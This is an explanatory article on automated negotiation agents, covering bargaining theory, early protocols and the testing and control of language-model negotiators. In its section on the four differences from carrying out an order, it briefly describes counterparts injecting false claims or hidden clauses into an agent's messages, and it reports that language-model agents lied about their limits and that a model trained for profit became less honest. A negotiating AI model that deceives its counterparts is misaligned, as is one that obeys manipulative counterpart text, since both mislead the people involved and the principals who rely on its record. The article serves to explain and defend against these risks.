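# AI agents that negotiate with other agents: how they are designed, tested and controlled

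## What negotiating software does that fixed-instruction software does not

Automated negotiation is bargaining by software. A person or organisation gives a program, which researchers call an agent, the job of reaching a deal. The agent makes offers, responds to counteroffers and, in some systems, closes the deal itself. The other party may be a human or another agent. Researchers have designed rules for negotiation between programs since 1980. Early agents exchanged numbers and short structured messages, while many recent ones run on large language models and negotiate in ordinary sentences.

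The party an agent negotiates for is its principal, and the other party, human or software, is its counterpart. Anthropic makes a similar distinction in its published guidance for its Claude language models. A principal is someone the model acts for and whose instructions carry weight, whereas a third party in the conversation only has interests that the model should consider. A supplier's agent can therefore ask a buyer's agent to pay more, but has no authority to order it to.

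Most commercial software does not negotiate. A purchasing program with the instruction "buy one machine at $900 or less" compares the seller's listed price with $900 and places the order only if the price is within that limit. The buyer chose the machine, the delivery terms and the maximum price before the program started. A negotiating agent starts with only some account of what different outcomes are worth to its principal, and it has to find terms that a seller with different wishes will also accept.

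*Automated Negotiation* (Jennings, Faratin and colleagues, 2001) describes negotiation as a search through a space of possible agreements. Each open issue is one dimension of the space, so a sale with an unsettled price and delivery date has two, and every complete offer is a point. Each side has a region of points it would accept and usually can't see the other side's region. The search ends when an offer falls where the two regions overlap, or when the rules end it. A reply that the price is fine but the delivery is too late helps the proposer choose its next offer, while a bare refusal gives it very little information.

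The protocol is the set of public rules that fix who may send which message when, and what makes a deal binding. An agent's strategy is its private method for choosing offers and deciding what to accept. How much the strategy matters depends on the protocol. In some auctions, a bidder can do no better than to bid up to its true limit, but open-ended bargaining leaves much more room for strategy.

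### The sale of a machine

Suppose a factory wants to buy a machine. The machine is worth $1,000 to the factory if it arrives in four weeks and $1,200 if it arrives in one, because the production line stands idle until it arrives. Supplying the machine costs the seller $800 with slow delivery and $900 with fast delivery, which requires overtime and a special truck.

These four figures are the parties' reservation values, the worst terms each would accept before walking away. A reservation value often comes from the best alternative to the deal. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) gives the example of a buyer who can get a kilogram of rice on the open market for $2 and a seller who can sell it there for $1, so neither has a reason to accept anything worse from the other. In the machine sale, the factory has a separate reservation value for each delivery date. An agent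 that knows only "at most $1,200" could pay $1,150 for a machine that arrives in four weeks and lose its principal $150.

The bargaining zone is the set of deals that both sides prefer to no deal. For four-week delivery it runs from $800 to $1,000, and for one-week delivery from $900 to $1,200. The width of each range is the surplus, the total gain the deal creates over no deal. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) writes the surplus as b − s, the buyer's limit minus the seller's. When b is smaller than s, the zone is empty and the right outcome is no deal.

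| Delivery | Buyer's limit | Seller's limit | Surplus | Price that splits it equally | Gain to each side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four weeks | $1,000 | $800 | $200 | $900 | $100 |
| One week | $1,200 | $900 | $300 | $1,050 | $150 |

If two agents assume the usual four-week delivery and negotiate only the price, they might open at $820 and $990, make small concessions and settle at $900. Each principal gains $100, which looks fair, but together they miss out on another $100. Earlier delivery would cost the seller an extra $100 and be worth an extra $200 to the factory, so combining it with a $150 price increase would leave each side $50 better off. The same change would improve any four-week deal, whatever its price.

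Economists call a deal Pareto-efficient if no change could make one side better off without making the other worse off. Every one-week deal between $900 and $1,200 passes that test, and no four-week deal does. At a price of p, the buyer gains 1,200 − p and the seller gains p − 900, so their combined gain is always $300, and more skilful haggling over the price would not have raised it. *From Chats to Markets* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that price only moves surplus from one side to the other, while terms that the two sides value differently, such as delivery speed or a returns policy, can create it.

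Their experiments suggest that language-model agents often miss it. Five models played both buyers and sellers in 160 simulated trading tasks. Only 0.6 to 8.2 per cent of negotiations ran out of time, depending on the model, but the contracts left about 33 to 43 per cent of the maximum joint surplus unclaimed. The four-week machine deal, which captures $200 of a possible $300, is at the better end of that range.

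The fixed order to buy at $900 can't produce the good deal either, because the seller earns nothing on a one-week delivery at that price and has no reason to offer it. The factory could raise its fixed order to $1,200 for fast delivery, but then a seller who learns of this will charge $1,200 and keep the whole gain. Whoever writes a fixed order has to guess the seller's costs in advance.

### The Nash bargaining solution

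Pareto efficiency settles the delivery date and leaves the price wide open. A one-week deal at $901 is efficient, and so is one at $1,199. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, proposed a way to pick a single point: choose the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over no deal. For one-week delivery the product is

(1,200 − p) × (p − 900),

which peaks at p = $1,050, where it equals 150 × 150 = 22,500. The best four-week deal, at $900, yields only 100 × 100 = 10,000. So the Nash solution is one week at $1,050.

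Nash derived the product, which looks arbitrary, from four conditions that a fair bargain should meet. No available deal should be better for both sides than the chosen one. If the parties rule out some of the other deals, the chosen deal should stay the same. If the situation looks the same from both sides, both should gain equally. Finally, changing the units used to measure a person's satisfaction shouldn't change the chosen deal, because those units are arbitrary.

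The proof starts by rescaling each side's units so that the deal with the largest product has gains of (1, 1). No other deal's gains can then add up to more than 2. If they did, a lottery giving a small chance of that deal and otherwise (1, 1) would have a product larger than 1, and Nash counts lotteries as possible deals. All the options therefore fit inside a larger, symmetrical square with one edge on the line where the gains sum to 2. In that square, (1, 1) is the only deal that satisfies symmetry and efficiency. By the condition about ruling out deals, it remains the solution when the extra options are removed.

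Money makes the problem much easier. In Nash's own example, Bill and Jack have no money and swap small possessions. In the solution, Bill gives Jack a ball that is worth 2 to Bill and only 1 to Jack. This reduces their total gain slightly, but without the ball Jack would gain too little from the swap. Bill and Jack gain 12 and 5 with it (product 60), and 14 and 4 without it (product 56). If Bill could pay Jack cash instead, he would keep the ball. With money, the parties can choose the arrangement with the largest total gain and use a payment to split that gain equally. In the machine sale, they likewise choose the delivery date that produces the $300 gain and set the price to divide it.

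However, an agent can't simply compute the Nash solution, because Nash assumed that both bargainers are highly rational, equally skilled and fully informed about each other's preferences. The factory's agent doesn't know the seller's $900. The factory's own figures may also be unreliable, since Jennings and colleagues point out that people find it extremely hard to state consistent preferences over outcomes, let alone put numbers on them. If nobody tells the agent that an early delivery is worth $200, it has no reason to ask for one. Bargaining researchers mostly use the Nash solution to judge deals that agents reach by other means.

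### Four differences from carrying out an order

The machine sale differs from the $900 order in four ways. It has no single correct outcome, the outcome depends on what the seller chooses to do, the messages come from someone who profits when the factory pays more, and each side could gain money by learning the other's private figures.

A tester can check the fixed order completely. The program should buy at $899 but not at $901. Telling correct behaviour from incorrect is known in software engineering as the "test oracle problem", and *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, describes it as a bottleneck for automated testing. The problem is worse in bargaining, because a one-week deal at $1,020 and one at $1,080 are both legitimate. *Can Automated Agents Proficiently Negotiate With Humans?* (Lin and Kraus, 2010) lists several possible criteria for a good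 negotiating agent, including the highest payoff for its own side, the highest combined payoff and the largest number of agreements, but does not name a best one. The principal has to choose, since an agent that closes every deal may well be giving too much away.

Some of this behaviour does have a right answer, and it makes sense to assess that part separately. Whether a price breaks the principal's limit is a matter of arithmetic, and Bergemann and colleagues score it apart from the share of surplus an agent wins and the rate at which pairs of agents reach deals. Their prompts told every agent to check each price against its limit. Even so, GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, accepted a losing price as seller in 2.3 per cent of negotiations where no bargaining zone existed; another OpenAI model, o3, never did. A small failure rate matters when a company runs thousands of negotiations, and ordinary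 code outside the language model can check the limit without error. But that code won't flag a deal within the limit, even if a counterpart manipulated the agent into paying $1,190 for fast delivery, so someone also has to review results over many deals.

Because sellers can choose how to respond, an opening offer of $950 may draw a counter-offer from one and end the conversation with another. A test score therefore describes how an agent performs against a particular opponent, and a developer who tests an agent only against copies of itself learns little about how it will do against others. Game theory can identify the best strategy in some settings, but these strategies tend to need too much computation to use. Designers instead build rules of thumb, including formulas for how fast to concede. Jennings and colleagues stress that these rules need extensive simulation because nobody can reliably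 predict how they will behave.

Lin and Kraus argue that an agent facing people needs one component that decides on offers and another that learns the counterpart's preferences and strategy from its actions. The resulting estimate is called an opponent model. It has to allow for behaviour that pure calculation wouldn't predict. In one experiment they cite, people rejected unfair splits of money more often when the offer came from a human than when it came from a computer. The counterpart can learn too. If it meets the same agent every week, it can work out that the agent always gives in on the fifth round, so a predictable strategy is a security weakness. A principal can't sensibly demand a guaranteed price under $1,000, but it can set limits and inspect the record of how the agent bargained.

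In a negotiation, a damaging message can be well-formed, whereas hostile input in software security usually breaks a program's rules. The seller can write "Our cost for one-week delivery is $1,020", which in this case is false. In 2001, Jennings and colleagues advised that an agent should discount an argument according to its sender's credibility. Language models add the danger of prompt injection, in which the model wrongly treats text from an outside party as an instruction. It is useful to separate talk from commitment. In the simulator that Bergemann and colleagues built, an agent sends free text with one command and makes a binding offer with another, so a price mentioned in conversation is not binding.

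That separation only protects terms that the formal offer covers. Liu and colleagues tested this with a scripted buyer that offered the full asking price but hid an extreme clause, such as a right to refunds for a century, in the accompanying prose. The two models they tried as sellers spotted and refused such clauses. That's encouraging, but the test was small and its script was fixed. A real counterpart can rephrase and try again, so tests need adversaries that adapt. Oversight also needs a clear rule that only the principal can widen what the agent may agree to, whatever the counterpart writes. Developers now try to record what the agent may accept in a checkable statement called a mandate.

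Private information is the hardest of the four to handle, because hiding everything is also costly. If the seller learns that the factory would pay $1,200, it can hold out for nearly that much, and the factory loses up to $150 compared with the equal split. The reservation value should therefore be protected much like a password, and a careful designer might keep it away from the component that writes messages. But if neither side reveals anything about delivery, they may never find the extra $100. The factory's agent can reveal how much it values speed without revealing its limit by offering a choice between four weeks at $850 and one week at $1,050. Both leave the factory a gain of $150, while the seller earns $50 on the first and $150 on the second, so it will pick the fast delivery.

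Some good deals will fail even between excellent agents, so a tester shouldn't count each failure as a bug. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when both sides have private limits, no protocol can in general guarantee that every worthwhile trade happens while also keeping both sides willing to take part, giving them no reason to misstate their limits, and running without outside money.

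Theory also predicts that when only one side knows the other's limit, the informed side takes most of the surplus. Miceli-Barone and colleagues found the reverse in all five language models they tested. The uninformed agents opened with extreme offers, often ones the counterpart could not accept, while the informed agents opened more softly and conceded more. The agents were also dishonest about their limits, but gained nothing from it. Training may change that. When the researchers trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to maximise its own bargaining profit, it won better deals and became less honest. A principal who looks only at the prices would see an improvement, so someone also has to read what the agent told the other side.

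## 1980 to 2000: protocols and computed strategies for bargaining programs

The earliest bargaining programs all worked for the same system, so their designers had no reason to make them lie about their limits. *The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) set out rules for computers in a network to share work without a central controller, and *Negotiation as a Metaphor for Distributed Problem Solving* (Davis and Smith, 1981) defined the setting as cooperative. Researchers then spent two decades extending the idea to programs with different owners and conflicting aims. They believed that a designer who can't control how other people build their agents can still choose the rules, and that under good rules an agent would do best by behaving well. This was true in some settings but provably false in others.

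### The Contract Net

In the Contract Net, a computer with a task to assign is the manager, and the computer that carries it out is the contractor. Any computer can take either role, and a contractor can split its task and become the manager for the parts.

The manager broadcasts an announcement with four parts: a short description of the task, the conditions a bidder must meet, the information a bid must contain, and a deadline. Each eligible computer ranks the announcement against others it has received and, once idle, bids on the highest-ranked one. The manager ranks the bids and sends an award to the winner. It can send the award before the deadline if a good enough bid arrives.

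Smith's example is a simulated network that tracks vehicle traffic. Some computers have processing power but no sensors, so they announce a sensing task and ask bidders for their position and a list of their sensors. In the sample exchange, computer 42 offers three sensors and computer 25 awards it a contract to use two of them. A manager selects bidders to get a good spread of locations and sensor types, while a sensor computer chooses the nearest manager because communication is easier over short distances. Smith calls this mutual selection, and it is the main reason to describe the process as negotiation, since no prices are involved.

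Bids are binding, so if a computer with several open bids wins more than one task, the extra tasks wait in a queue. Smith considered letting winners refuse tasks, but that would add at least one more message per transaction. Allowing only one open bid at a time would leave computers idle while they waited to hear whether they had won.

The factory from the machine sale could use the same three messages. It announces that it needs one machine within four weeks and asks bidders for a price and a delivery date. A seller bids $1,050 for one-week delivery, and the factory awards it the contract. Because the factory asked for a date, the seller could offer the faster delivery that creates the extra $100. But the basic exchange has no counteroffer. A seller working for its own profit also has an incentive to bid above its cost, whereas Smith's sensor computers gained nothing by misreporting their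 positions.

When several sellers compete, a change in the payment rule can remove the incentive to bid above cost. Suppose three sellers could deliver in one week at costs of $900, $960 and $1,020. If the lowest bidder wins and receives its own bid, the first seller will try to guess the second seller's bid and go just below it. If the lowest bidder wins but receives the second-lowest bid, the first seller gains nothing by guessing. It bids $900 and receives $960. A higher bid would not have raised that payment and could have lost the sale. Aldridge (2026), in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, describes the equivalent result for competing buyers, which William Vickrey published in 1961. The result was a model for designers of agent protocols, who hoped to make truthfulness the best strategy in general so that agents would not need to spend effort on strategizing.

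### Alternating offers

With a single seller, there is no second bid to set the price. Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, analysed a protocol for two parties who must divide a pie of size 1. One proposes a division. The other either accepts, which ends the bargaining, or rejects and makes the next proposal. They can continue indefinitely, but both lose something by delaying.

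Rubinstein looked for a perfect equilibrium. This is a pair of strategies in which each side's plan is still its best choice after any sequence of offers, so neither can gain from a threat that it would not want to carry out. Suppose that a dollar gained one round later is worth only d_b dollars to the buyer now and d_s dollars to the seller, where both numbers are between 0 and 1. Let x be the share the buyer keeps when it is the one proposing, and y the share the seller keeps when it proposes. The seller will accept any offer at least as good as waiting a round to make its own proposal, so the buyer offers exactly that much and no more:

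1 − x = d_s × y

The same reasoning for the seller's proposal gives 1 − y = d_b × x. Solving the two equations gives the buyer's share when it moves first:

x = (1 − d_s) / (1 − d_b × d_s)

In the machine sale, one-week delivery creates a surplus of $300. Say each round of delay costs the factory 20 per cent of its gain, because its production line is idle, and costs the seller only 5 per cent. Then x is 0.05/0.24, or about 0.21. The factory should open at $1,137.50, which leaves it a gain of $62.50, and the seller should accept at once. A side's share falls as it becomes less patient. If the two sides are equally patient and rounds are short, the split approaches half each, which is the Nash solution of $1,050. In another version, each round costs each party a fixed sum, and if the first proposer has the lower cost, it takes the entire surplus, however small the difference.

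The calculation requires each side to know the other's limit and patience. It also assumes that both sides reason this way, and a recent experiment suggests how much that assumption can matter. In *Beating the Pool, Not the Game*, Srivastava and Aglan (2026) built a rule-based agent for a competition against humans, language-model agents and simpler programs. The organisers scored each result by its percentile among earlier results in the same situation. Srivastava and Aglan then replayed samples of 4,000 logged bargaining games with different versions of the agent. A version that relied only on equilibrium shares, using Rubinstein's formula wherever the number of rounds was unknown, scored about 25 percentile points per game below the full agent.

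Much of the gap depends on a statistical model of how opponents would have answered offers they never received. But between 418 and 678 of the points came from replays in which every opponent decision came from the logs. Past players had mostly settled near even splits, so an agent that demanded or settled for the share that theory assigned to it did worse than one that took those players' habits into account.

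### Monotonic concession and the Zeuthen strategy

Rubinstein's bargainers agree in the first round, so his model doesn't much resemble haggling. Jeffrey Rosenschein and Gilad Zlotkin's book *Rules of Encounter* (1994) named a procedure that is more like haggling, the "monotonic concession protocol". Endriss's *Bilateral Negotiation* (2006) sets out its rules.

In each round, both agents make a proposal at the same time. After the first round, each agent must either repeat its last proposal or make one that the other agent likes better. They reach a deal when one agent's proposal is at least as good for the other agent as that agent's own proposal. If both proposals meet this test, a coin toss decides between them. If neither agent concedes in a round, the talks end without a deal. The process must eventually stop because each new offer has to be better for the other side and the number of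 possible deals is finite.

These rules leave open who should concede and by how much. The Zeuthen strategy, from a 1930 book by the Danish economist Frederik Zeuthen, answers both questions with a measure of how much risk of breakdown each side can afford:

risk = (gain from own offer − gain from the other's offer) / gain from own offer

Suppose the factory and the seller have settled on one-week delivery. The seller is asking $1,100 and the buyer is offering $950.

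| | Gain from own offer | Gain from the other's offer | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller, asking $1,100 | $200 | $50 | 150/200 = 0.75 |
| Buyer, offering $950 | $250 | $100 | 150/250 = 0.60 |

The buyer can accept the seller's offer and gain $100, or hold out for $250 and perhaps get nothing. Holding out is the better choice only if the chance of breakdown is below 60 per cent. The seller can tolerate a chance of up to 75 per cent because the buyer's offer is worth so little to it. The side that can tolerate less risk concedes, which here is the buyer.

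The buyer should concede just enough to make the seller's risk the smaller one, which here means offering slightly more than $1,000. At $1,001, the seller's risk is 99/200, or 0.495, and the buyer's is 99/199, or about 0.497, so the seller concedes next. The seller drops to $1,098, the buyer goes to $1,003, and after about fifty small concessions they meet at $1,050.

They arrive at the Nash solution because comparing risks under the rule is equivalent to comparing Nash products. If you write out the condition "the buyer's risk is no greater than the seller's" and clear the fractions, you get "the product of the two gains is no greater at the buyer's offer than at the seller's". The buyer's offer of $950 gives a product of 250 × 50 = 12,500, and the seller's offer of $1,100 gives 100 × 200 = 20,000. At each step, the agent whose offer has the smaller product concedes, so the product rises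 until it reaches its maximum. John Harsanyi proved this in 1956. He also showed that the strategy follows from a few assumptions about rational bargainers who can correctly estimate each other's chances of refusing.

Endriss points out a weakness in the last step. Suppose the buyer is at $1,049 and the seller at $1,051. Their risks are equal, so the strategy requires both to concede, although one concession would be enough. A seller who knows that the buyer will follow the strategy does better by not conceding. If both agents reason like this, neither concedes, the talks fail, and they lose $300 over a $2 difference. The agents can choose at random whether to concede, with probabilities that give neither a reason to deviate, but then some negotiations will fail by chance.

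Endriss also describes a single-round protocol that reaches the same kind of deal. Each agent submits one proposal, and the one with the higher product of gains wins. An agent does best by proposing the deal it likes most among those with the highest possible product. This is much simpler than fifty rounds of concessions, but both protocols require each agent to know how much the other gains from a deal. To calculate the seller's risk of 0.75, the buyer's agent must know that fast delivery costs the seller $900. If the seller claims a cost of $980 and the buyer's agent believes it, both protocols lead to a price of $1,090, and the seller's real gain rises from $150 to $190.

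### Rules that make lying unprofitable

Rosenschein and Zlotkin studied this kind of manipulation in a setting where agents trade tasks instead of money. In an example from Endriss, Ann and Bob are postal workers who both have letters for the same two addresses, one two miles to the left of the post office and the other a mile to the right. Visiting both addresses and returning is a six-mile trip. If they share the work, the one who goes left saves two miles and the one who goes right saves four. They toss a coin for the shorter trip, so each saves three miles on average.

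Now suppose Bob hides his letter for the right-hand address. He appears to have only a four-mile trip to the left, so sending him left would save him nothing. The product of their savings is highest when Ann goes left and Bob goes right. Bob delivers the hidden letter on that trip and saves four miles for certain.

Rosenschein and Zlotkin's remedy was to allow only "all-or-nothing" deals, in which a weighted lottery picks one agent to deliver everything. If Ann and Bob are honest, each has an even chance of making the full six-mile trip and saves three miles on average. If Bob hides the letter, the lottery that maximizes the product of the agents' apparent savings gives him a one-in-three chance of making the full trip, but when Ann is picked he must still walk two miles to deliver the hidden letter. His expected distance is 6 × 1/3 + 2 × 2/3, or 3.33 miles, compared with 3 if he tells the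 truth.

This is the early programme's most successful result, because nobody has to inspect Bob's bag or rely on his honesty. Rosenschein and Zlotkin proved that an agent never gains by hiding tasks under this rule wherever doing two sets of tasks together takes no more work than doing them separately. In some of these settings, though, an agent can still gain by inventing a task, particularly if it can produce a fake letter on demand. The rule also works on Bob because he still has to deliver the letter he hides. It would not deter a seller from overstating its cost by $80, because that lie leaves the seller with no errand to run.

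### Concession curves

By the late 1990s some researchers had stopped looking for the best strategy. Faratin, Sierra and Jennings (1998), in *Negotiation Decision Functions for Autonomous Agents*, were working on agents for British Telecom that would handle the steps in quoting a customer for a new network, such as the design, the legal check and the site survey. Agents for outside firms competed to vet customers, negotiating over price, quality, completion time and penalties. The agents had no information about one another's preferences or deadlines, or about whether a deal was possible. Faratin and colleagues concluded that an agent can't optimise an unknown function, so they gave it simple formulas for making offers and tested the formulas by experiment.

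The best known of these formulas makes an agent's offers depend on time. For a buyer negotiating a price, with a deadline at round T, it is:

a(t) = k + (1 − k) × (t/T)^(1/β)

offer at round t = min + a(t) × (max − min)

Here min is the lowest price the buyer would propose and max is its limit. The constant k sets the opening offer, and β sets the shape of the curve. When β is below 1 the agent hardly moves until the deadline is close. Negotiation researchers call this Boulware, after a General Electric executive known for making one firm offer. When β is above 1 the agent gives way early, and Faratin and colleagues call it a Conceder. For a factory that opens at $900 (k = 0) and has a limit of $1,200 and ten rounds, the offers are:

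| Round | Stubborn (β = 0.2) | Linear (β = 1) | Yielding (β = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $900 | $960 | $1,117 |
| 5 | $909 | $1,050 | $1,161 |
| 8 | $998 | $1,140 | $1,187 |
| 10 | $1,200 | $1,200 | $1,200 |

The agent accepts an incoming offer when it is better than the one it was about to make. Suppose the stubborn buyer meets a seller who starts at $1,200 and comes down by $30 a round. At round eight the seller asks $960. The buyer was about to offer $998, so it accepts and keeps $240 of the $300 surplus. But if the seller's cost is $1,100 and its deadline is round eight, the same buyer has reached only $998 when the talks end, and both sides lose a worthwhile trade.

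Faratin and colleagues tested nine families of tactics against one another in two hundred randomly generated price negotiations. They had predicted that stubborn agents would do best when there was plenty of time. Those agents got good prices when they reached a deal, but they reached far fewer deals. Tactics with a roughly steady rate of concession did best on average. When the researchers charged for each message, even the Conceders did better than the stubborn agents, because they settled quickly. The researchers noted that these rankings depend on the mix of opponents.

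Buyers unexpectedly did better than sellers using the same tactics because of how the test was set up. Part of the advantage came from agents that copied the other side's last concession in percentage terms. If a buyer raises its offer from $950 to $1,000, an imitating seller cuts a $1,100 asking price by $55. If the seller instead drops from $1,100 to $1,050, an imitating buyer raises a $950 offer by only about $45. The rest of the advantage came from the buyer always making the first offer. The researchers took out the imitators to confirm the first cause and randomised which side made the first offer to remove the second.

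An agent can also blend several formulas. A seller might give the deadline formula three times the weight of the imitation formula, so if the first gives an asking price of $1,080 and the second gives $1,040, the seller asks $1,070. Faratin and colleagues used "strategy" to mean the way these weights change during a negotiation. The method needs little computation and no knowledge of the other side's limits. Its weakness is that each formula handles one issue at a time, so a price formula would not lead the factory's agent to propose paying $150 more for delivery three weeks sooner.

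### The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem

A better curve would win more deals, but by Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem no curve or protocol can win them all. The theorem concerns one buyer and one seller who each know only their own limit. The two limits must be statistically independent, and each must come from a known range. As *Two-Stage Mechanism Design for Electric Vehicle Charging with Day-Ahead Reservations* (2025) states the conditions, every part of each range must have some probability, and the interiors of the ranges must overlap. Then no protocol can have all four of these properties:

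- The parties trade whenever the buyer's limit is above the seller's, and never otherwise.
- Each side does best by revealing its true limit, provided the other does too.
- Neither side expects to lose by taking part, whatever its limit.
- The payments balance without money from outside.

The second condition does not exempt ordinary haggling, where nobody is expected to be truthful, because a trusted program could in principle replace any haggling procedure. It would ask both sides for their limits and then haggle for them as they would have done. Haggling therefore can't achieve full efficiency if such a program can't.

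Suppose, for example, that both limits for one-week delivery are equally likely to fall anywhere between $800 and $1,200. A buyer with a limit of $1,200 can pretend that it is $1,100, so the rules must leave it enough profit that it gains nothing by doing so. One way is to charge the buyer a price equal to the seller's limit. The buyer's report then affects whether it trades but not what it pays. By the same logic, the seller should receive an amount equal to the buyer's limit. In the machine sale, the factory would pay $900, the seller would receive $1,200, and a third party would have to supply the $300 difference.

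Other payment rules can divide the money differently, but they can't reduce the total needed to keep both sides honest. Over all possible pairs of limits, including those with no worthwhile trade, the average surplus is about $67. For both sides to be honest and willing to take part while every worthwhile trade goes ahead, the rules must leave each side an average gain of at least $67. Together these gains come to about $133, twice the surplus the trades create.

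No market design can have all of these properties, so Aldridge sorts designs by which one they give up. A fixed price of $1,000 keeps the last three but loses some trades. For example, a buyer willing to pay up to $990 and a seller willing to accept $850 would not trade. With the ranges above, the fixed price captures three-quarters of the available surplus on average. *Nearly Tight Regret Bounds for Profit Maximization in Bilateral Trade* (2025) shows that a fixed price is the only design in which honesty is best whatever the other side does, taking part never causes a loss, and the seller receives the buyer's entire payment.

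Another possibility is to let people shade their offers. In 1983, Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson studied a protocol in which both sides submit sealed offers and trade at the midpoint if the buyer's offer is at least the seller's. In its standard solution for these ranges, a buyer who values the item at $1,050 offers $1,000 and a seller with a cost of $1,000 asks $1,033, so they don't trade and lose a $50 surplus. The parties trade only when the surplus is at least $100. The theorem rules out capturing all the possible gains, but this protocol still captures about 84 per cent of them on average.

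It also has limits that a designer can use. If everyone knows that the seller's cost is below $1,000 and the buyer's value is above it, the ranges don't overlap and a price of $1,000 always works. Large markets are easier too. Preston McAfee showed in 1992 that a market can give traders a reason to report their values honestly by giving up at most one trade, the least valuable. Losing one trade matters little among a thousand traders, but with one buyer and one seller it may be the only trade possible.

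The best support for the early faith in rules is a 1993 experiment cited by Aldridge. Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder filled a double auction, where many buyers and sellers post prices, with programs that bid at random. When the rules barred the programs from trading at a loss, they achieved close to the same share of the possible gains as human traders. Without that restriction, they did not. Aldridge concludes that market structure accounts for most of the gains. That is persuasive for a crowded auction, where a buyer who misses one seller soon finds another, but two agents bargaining alone with private limits can't count on market structure to produce the same result.

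### Kasbah

Anthony Chavez and Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab let ordinary users try such agents in 1996. Their system, Kasbah, was an online marketplace where people created agents to buy and sell goods for them. A seller entered a desired price, a lowest acceptable price and a deadline, and picked one of three curves for lowering the price over time. A buyer instead set a highest acceptable price and picked a curve for raising the offer. The marketplace put matching agents in touch, the buying agent offered a price, and the selling agent accepted or rejected it.

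The factory could have described its side of the machine sale to Kasbah in a minute: start at $900, stop at $1,200, finish by Friday and concede slowly. The agents did not learn and had no model of their counterparts, so users could predict what their own agents would do. But this simplicity limited them to negotiating over money, so anything else that mattered, including the delivery date, had to be part of the description of the goods. Kasbah was an early trial of delegation more than a test of bargaining skill, and it provides little evidence of how such agents would fare against a determined opponent.

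### Protocol, strategy and preferences as separate parts

Few people would now build a Contract Net or Kasbah agent from the original description, but developers still separate the protocol, the strategy and the principal's preferences, as those systems did. Kraus (2001), in *Automated Negotiation and Decision Making in Multiagent Environments*, treats the choice of protocol and the choice of strategy as separate questions. In the machine sale, the preferences are the factory's $1,000 and $1,200. The protocol might be alternating offers with a ten-round limit, and the strategy might be a concession curve with β = 0.2. A developer can replace the curve without asking the factory to revalue fast delivery.

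Researchers still use many of these early protocols and strategies. In the supply-chain experiments in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), language-model agents alternate formal offers, accompanied by free text, for up to ten rounds. Srivastava and Aglan's entry in the 2026 competition combines Rubinstein's formula with a Boulware curve and data on how other players behave. It made no calls to a language model during play, and their account finished 26th of 71. Because fixed rules chose the agent's moves and templates supplied its words, Srivastava and Aglan could audit it afterwards. They ran 139,072 of its logged decisions through the same rules and reproduced all but one.

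A language model given a single prompt can blur these boundaries, since the same model may interpret the principal's wishes, pick the price and write the message. *Parallelism or Concession?* (2026) notes that separating the strategic decision from its wording has become especially relevant for such agents. The agent protocols of 2024 and 2025 mainly standardise tools, payment and identity, not this separation. If a factory's agent pays $1,190 for fast delivery, keeping the parts separate lets its owner find out whether someone entered the wrong limit, the strategy conceded too early, or the seller's message changed a number that it should never have been able to affect.

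## 2000 to 2019: tournaments and models of the opponent

By 2000, designers could use equilibrium calculations, which required knowing the other side's limits, or concession curves, which did not but came with no guarantee. *Learning about the opponent in automated bilateral negotiation*, a survey of the field by Baarslag, Hendrikx and colleagues (2015), adds that each calculated result applies only to a specific kind of negotiation.

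When an agent knows neither its rival's preferences nor its strategy, no single approach works best against every rival. Suppose the factory's agent may face either of two sellers and can't tell at the start which one it has met. The first never moves from $1,150 for one-week delivery, while the second drops its price by $50 whenever the factory repeats its last offer. If the agent holds firm at $950, it gets a low price from the second seller but no deal with the first. If it concedes quickly, it will reach a deal with either seller but overpay the second.

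Researchers therefore compared strategies by experiment, but each team used its own scenarios and often tested against simple opponents, so nobody could compare the results across teams. In 2010 a group of researchers founded the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition, or ANAC. They had seen annual contests for poker and trading programs give those fields a common benchmark, according to *The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition 2010–2015*.

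### The competition and its platform

ANAC ran on GENIUS, a platform that Lin, Kraus and colleagues (2012) describe in *Genius*. The platform stores scenarios, agents and protocols, and can run anything from one negotiation to a full tournament. It also supplies skeleton code, so entrants only have to write the strategy.

A scenario lists the issues and their possible values, and gives each side a private scoring function, called a utility function, that rates every deal from 0 to 1. In 2011 the rating was a weighted sum:

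utility = w₁ × e₁ + w₂ × e₂ + …

Each e is the rating of the agreed value of one issue, each w is the importance of that issue, and the weights add up to 1. In the machine sale, with prices between $800 and $1,200, the whole price range is worth $400 to the factory and fast delivery is worth $200. The factory's weights are therefore two-thirds for price and one-third for delivery. Both agents have the list of possible deals, but neither can see the other's weights or which values the other prefers.

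*Evaluating practical negotiating agents* (Baarslag, Fujita and colleagues, 2013) reports the 2011 competition in detail. Eighteen teams each submitted an agent and a scenario. Agents took turns to make offers and shared three minutes, so a slow calculation used up both sides' time. Both scored zero if they failed to agree. In some scenarios the organisers also reduced the value of later deals by multiplying their utility by dᵗ, where t runs from 0 at the start to 1 at the deadline. With the harshest setting in the final, d = 0.424, a deal worth 0.90 at the start was worth 0.59 at the halfway point.

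Every agent met every other agent in every scenario, once in each role. The qualifying round took 16,524 negotiations, and the best eight agents went on to the final. Agents could not carry over what they learned from one negotiation to the next.

The ranking depended only on an agent's own average utility. The organisers also considered counting how many negotiations each agent won, but that would have rewarded an agent for hurting its opponent even at a cost to itself. For research, the 2015 survey lists further measures, including the distance from a deal to the nearest Pareto-efficient deal and the distance to a fair one, such as the Nash solution. To calculate them for the machine sale, plot each deal as a point, with the factory's gain on one axis and the seller's on the other, and measure in a straight line:

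| Deal | Factory's gain | Seller's gain | Distance to nearest efficient deal | Distance to Nash solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four weeks, $900 | $100 | $100 | 71 | 71 |
| One week, $1,150 | $50 | $250 | 0 | 141 |
| One week, $1,050 | $150 | $150 | 0 | 0 |

The factory is better off with the first deal, even though that deal wastes $100 and the second wastes nothing. An agent's rank can therefore depend on whether agents are scored by their own gains or by how much their deals waste.

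### Three modules

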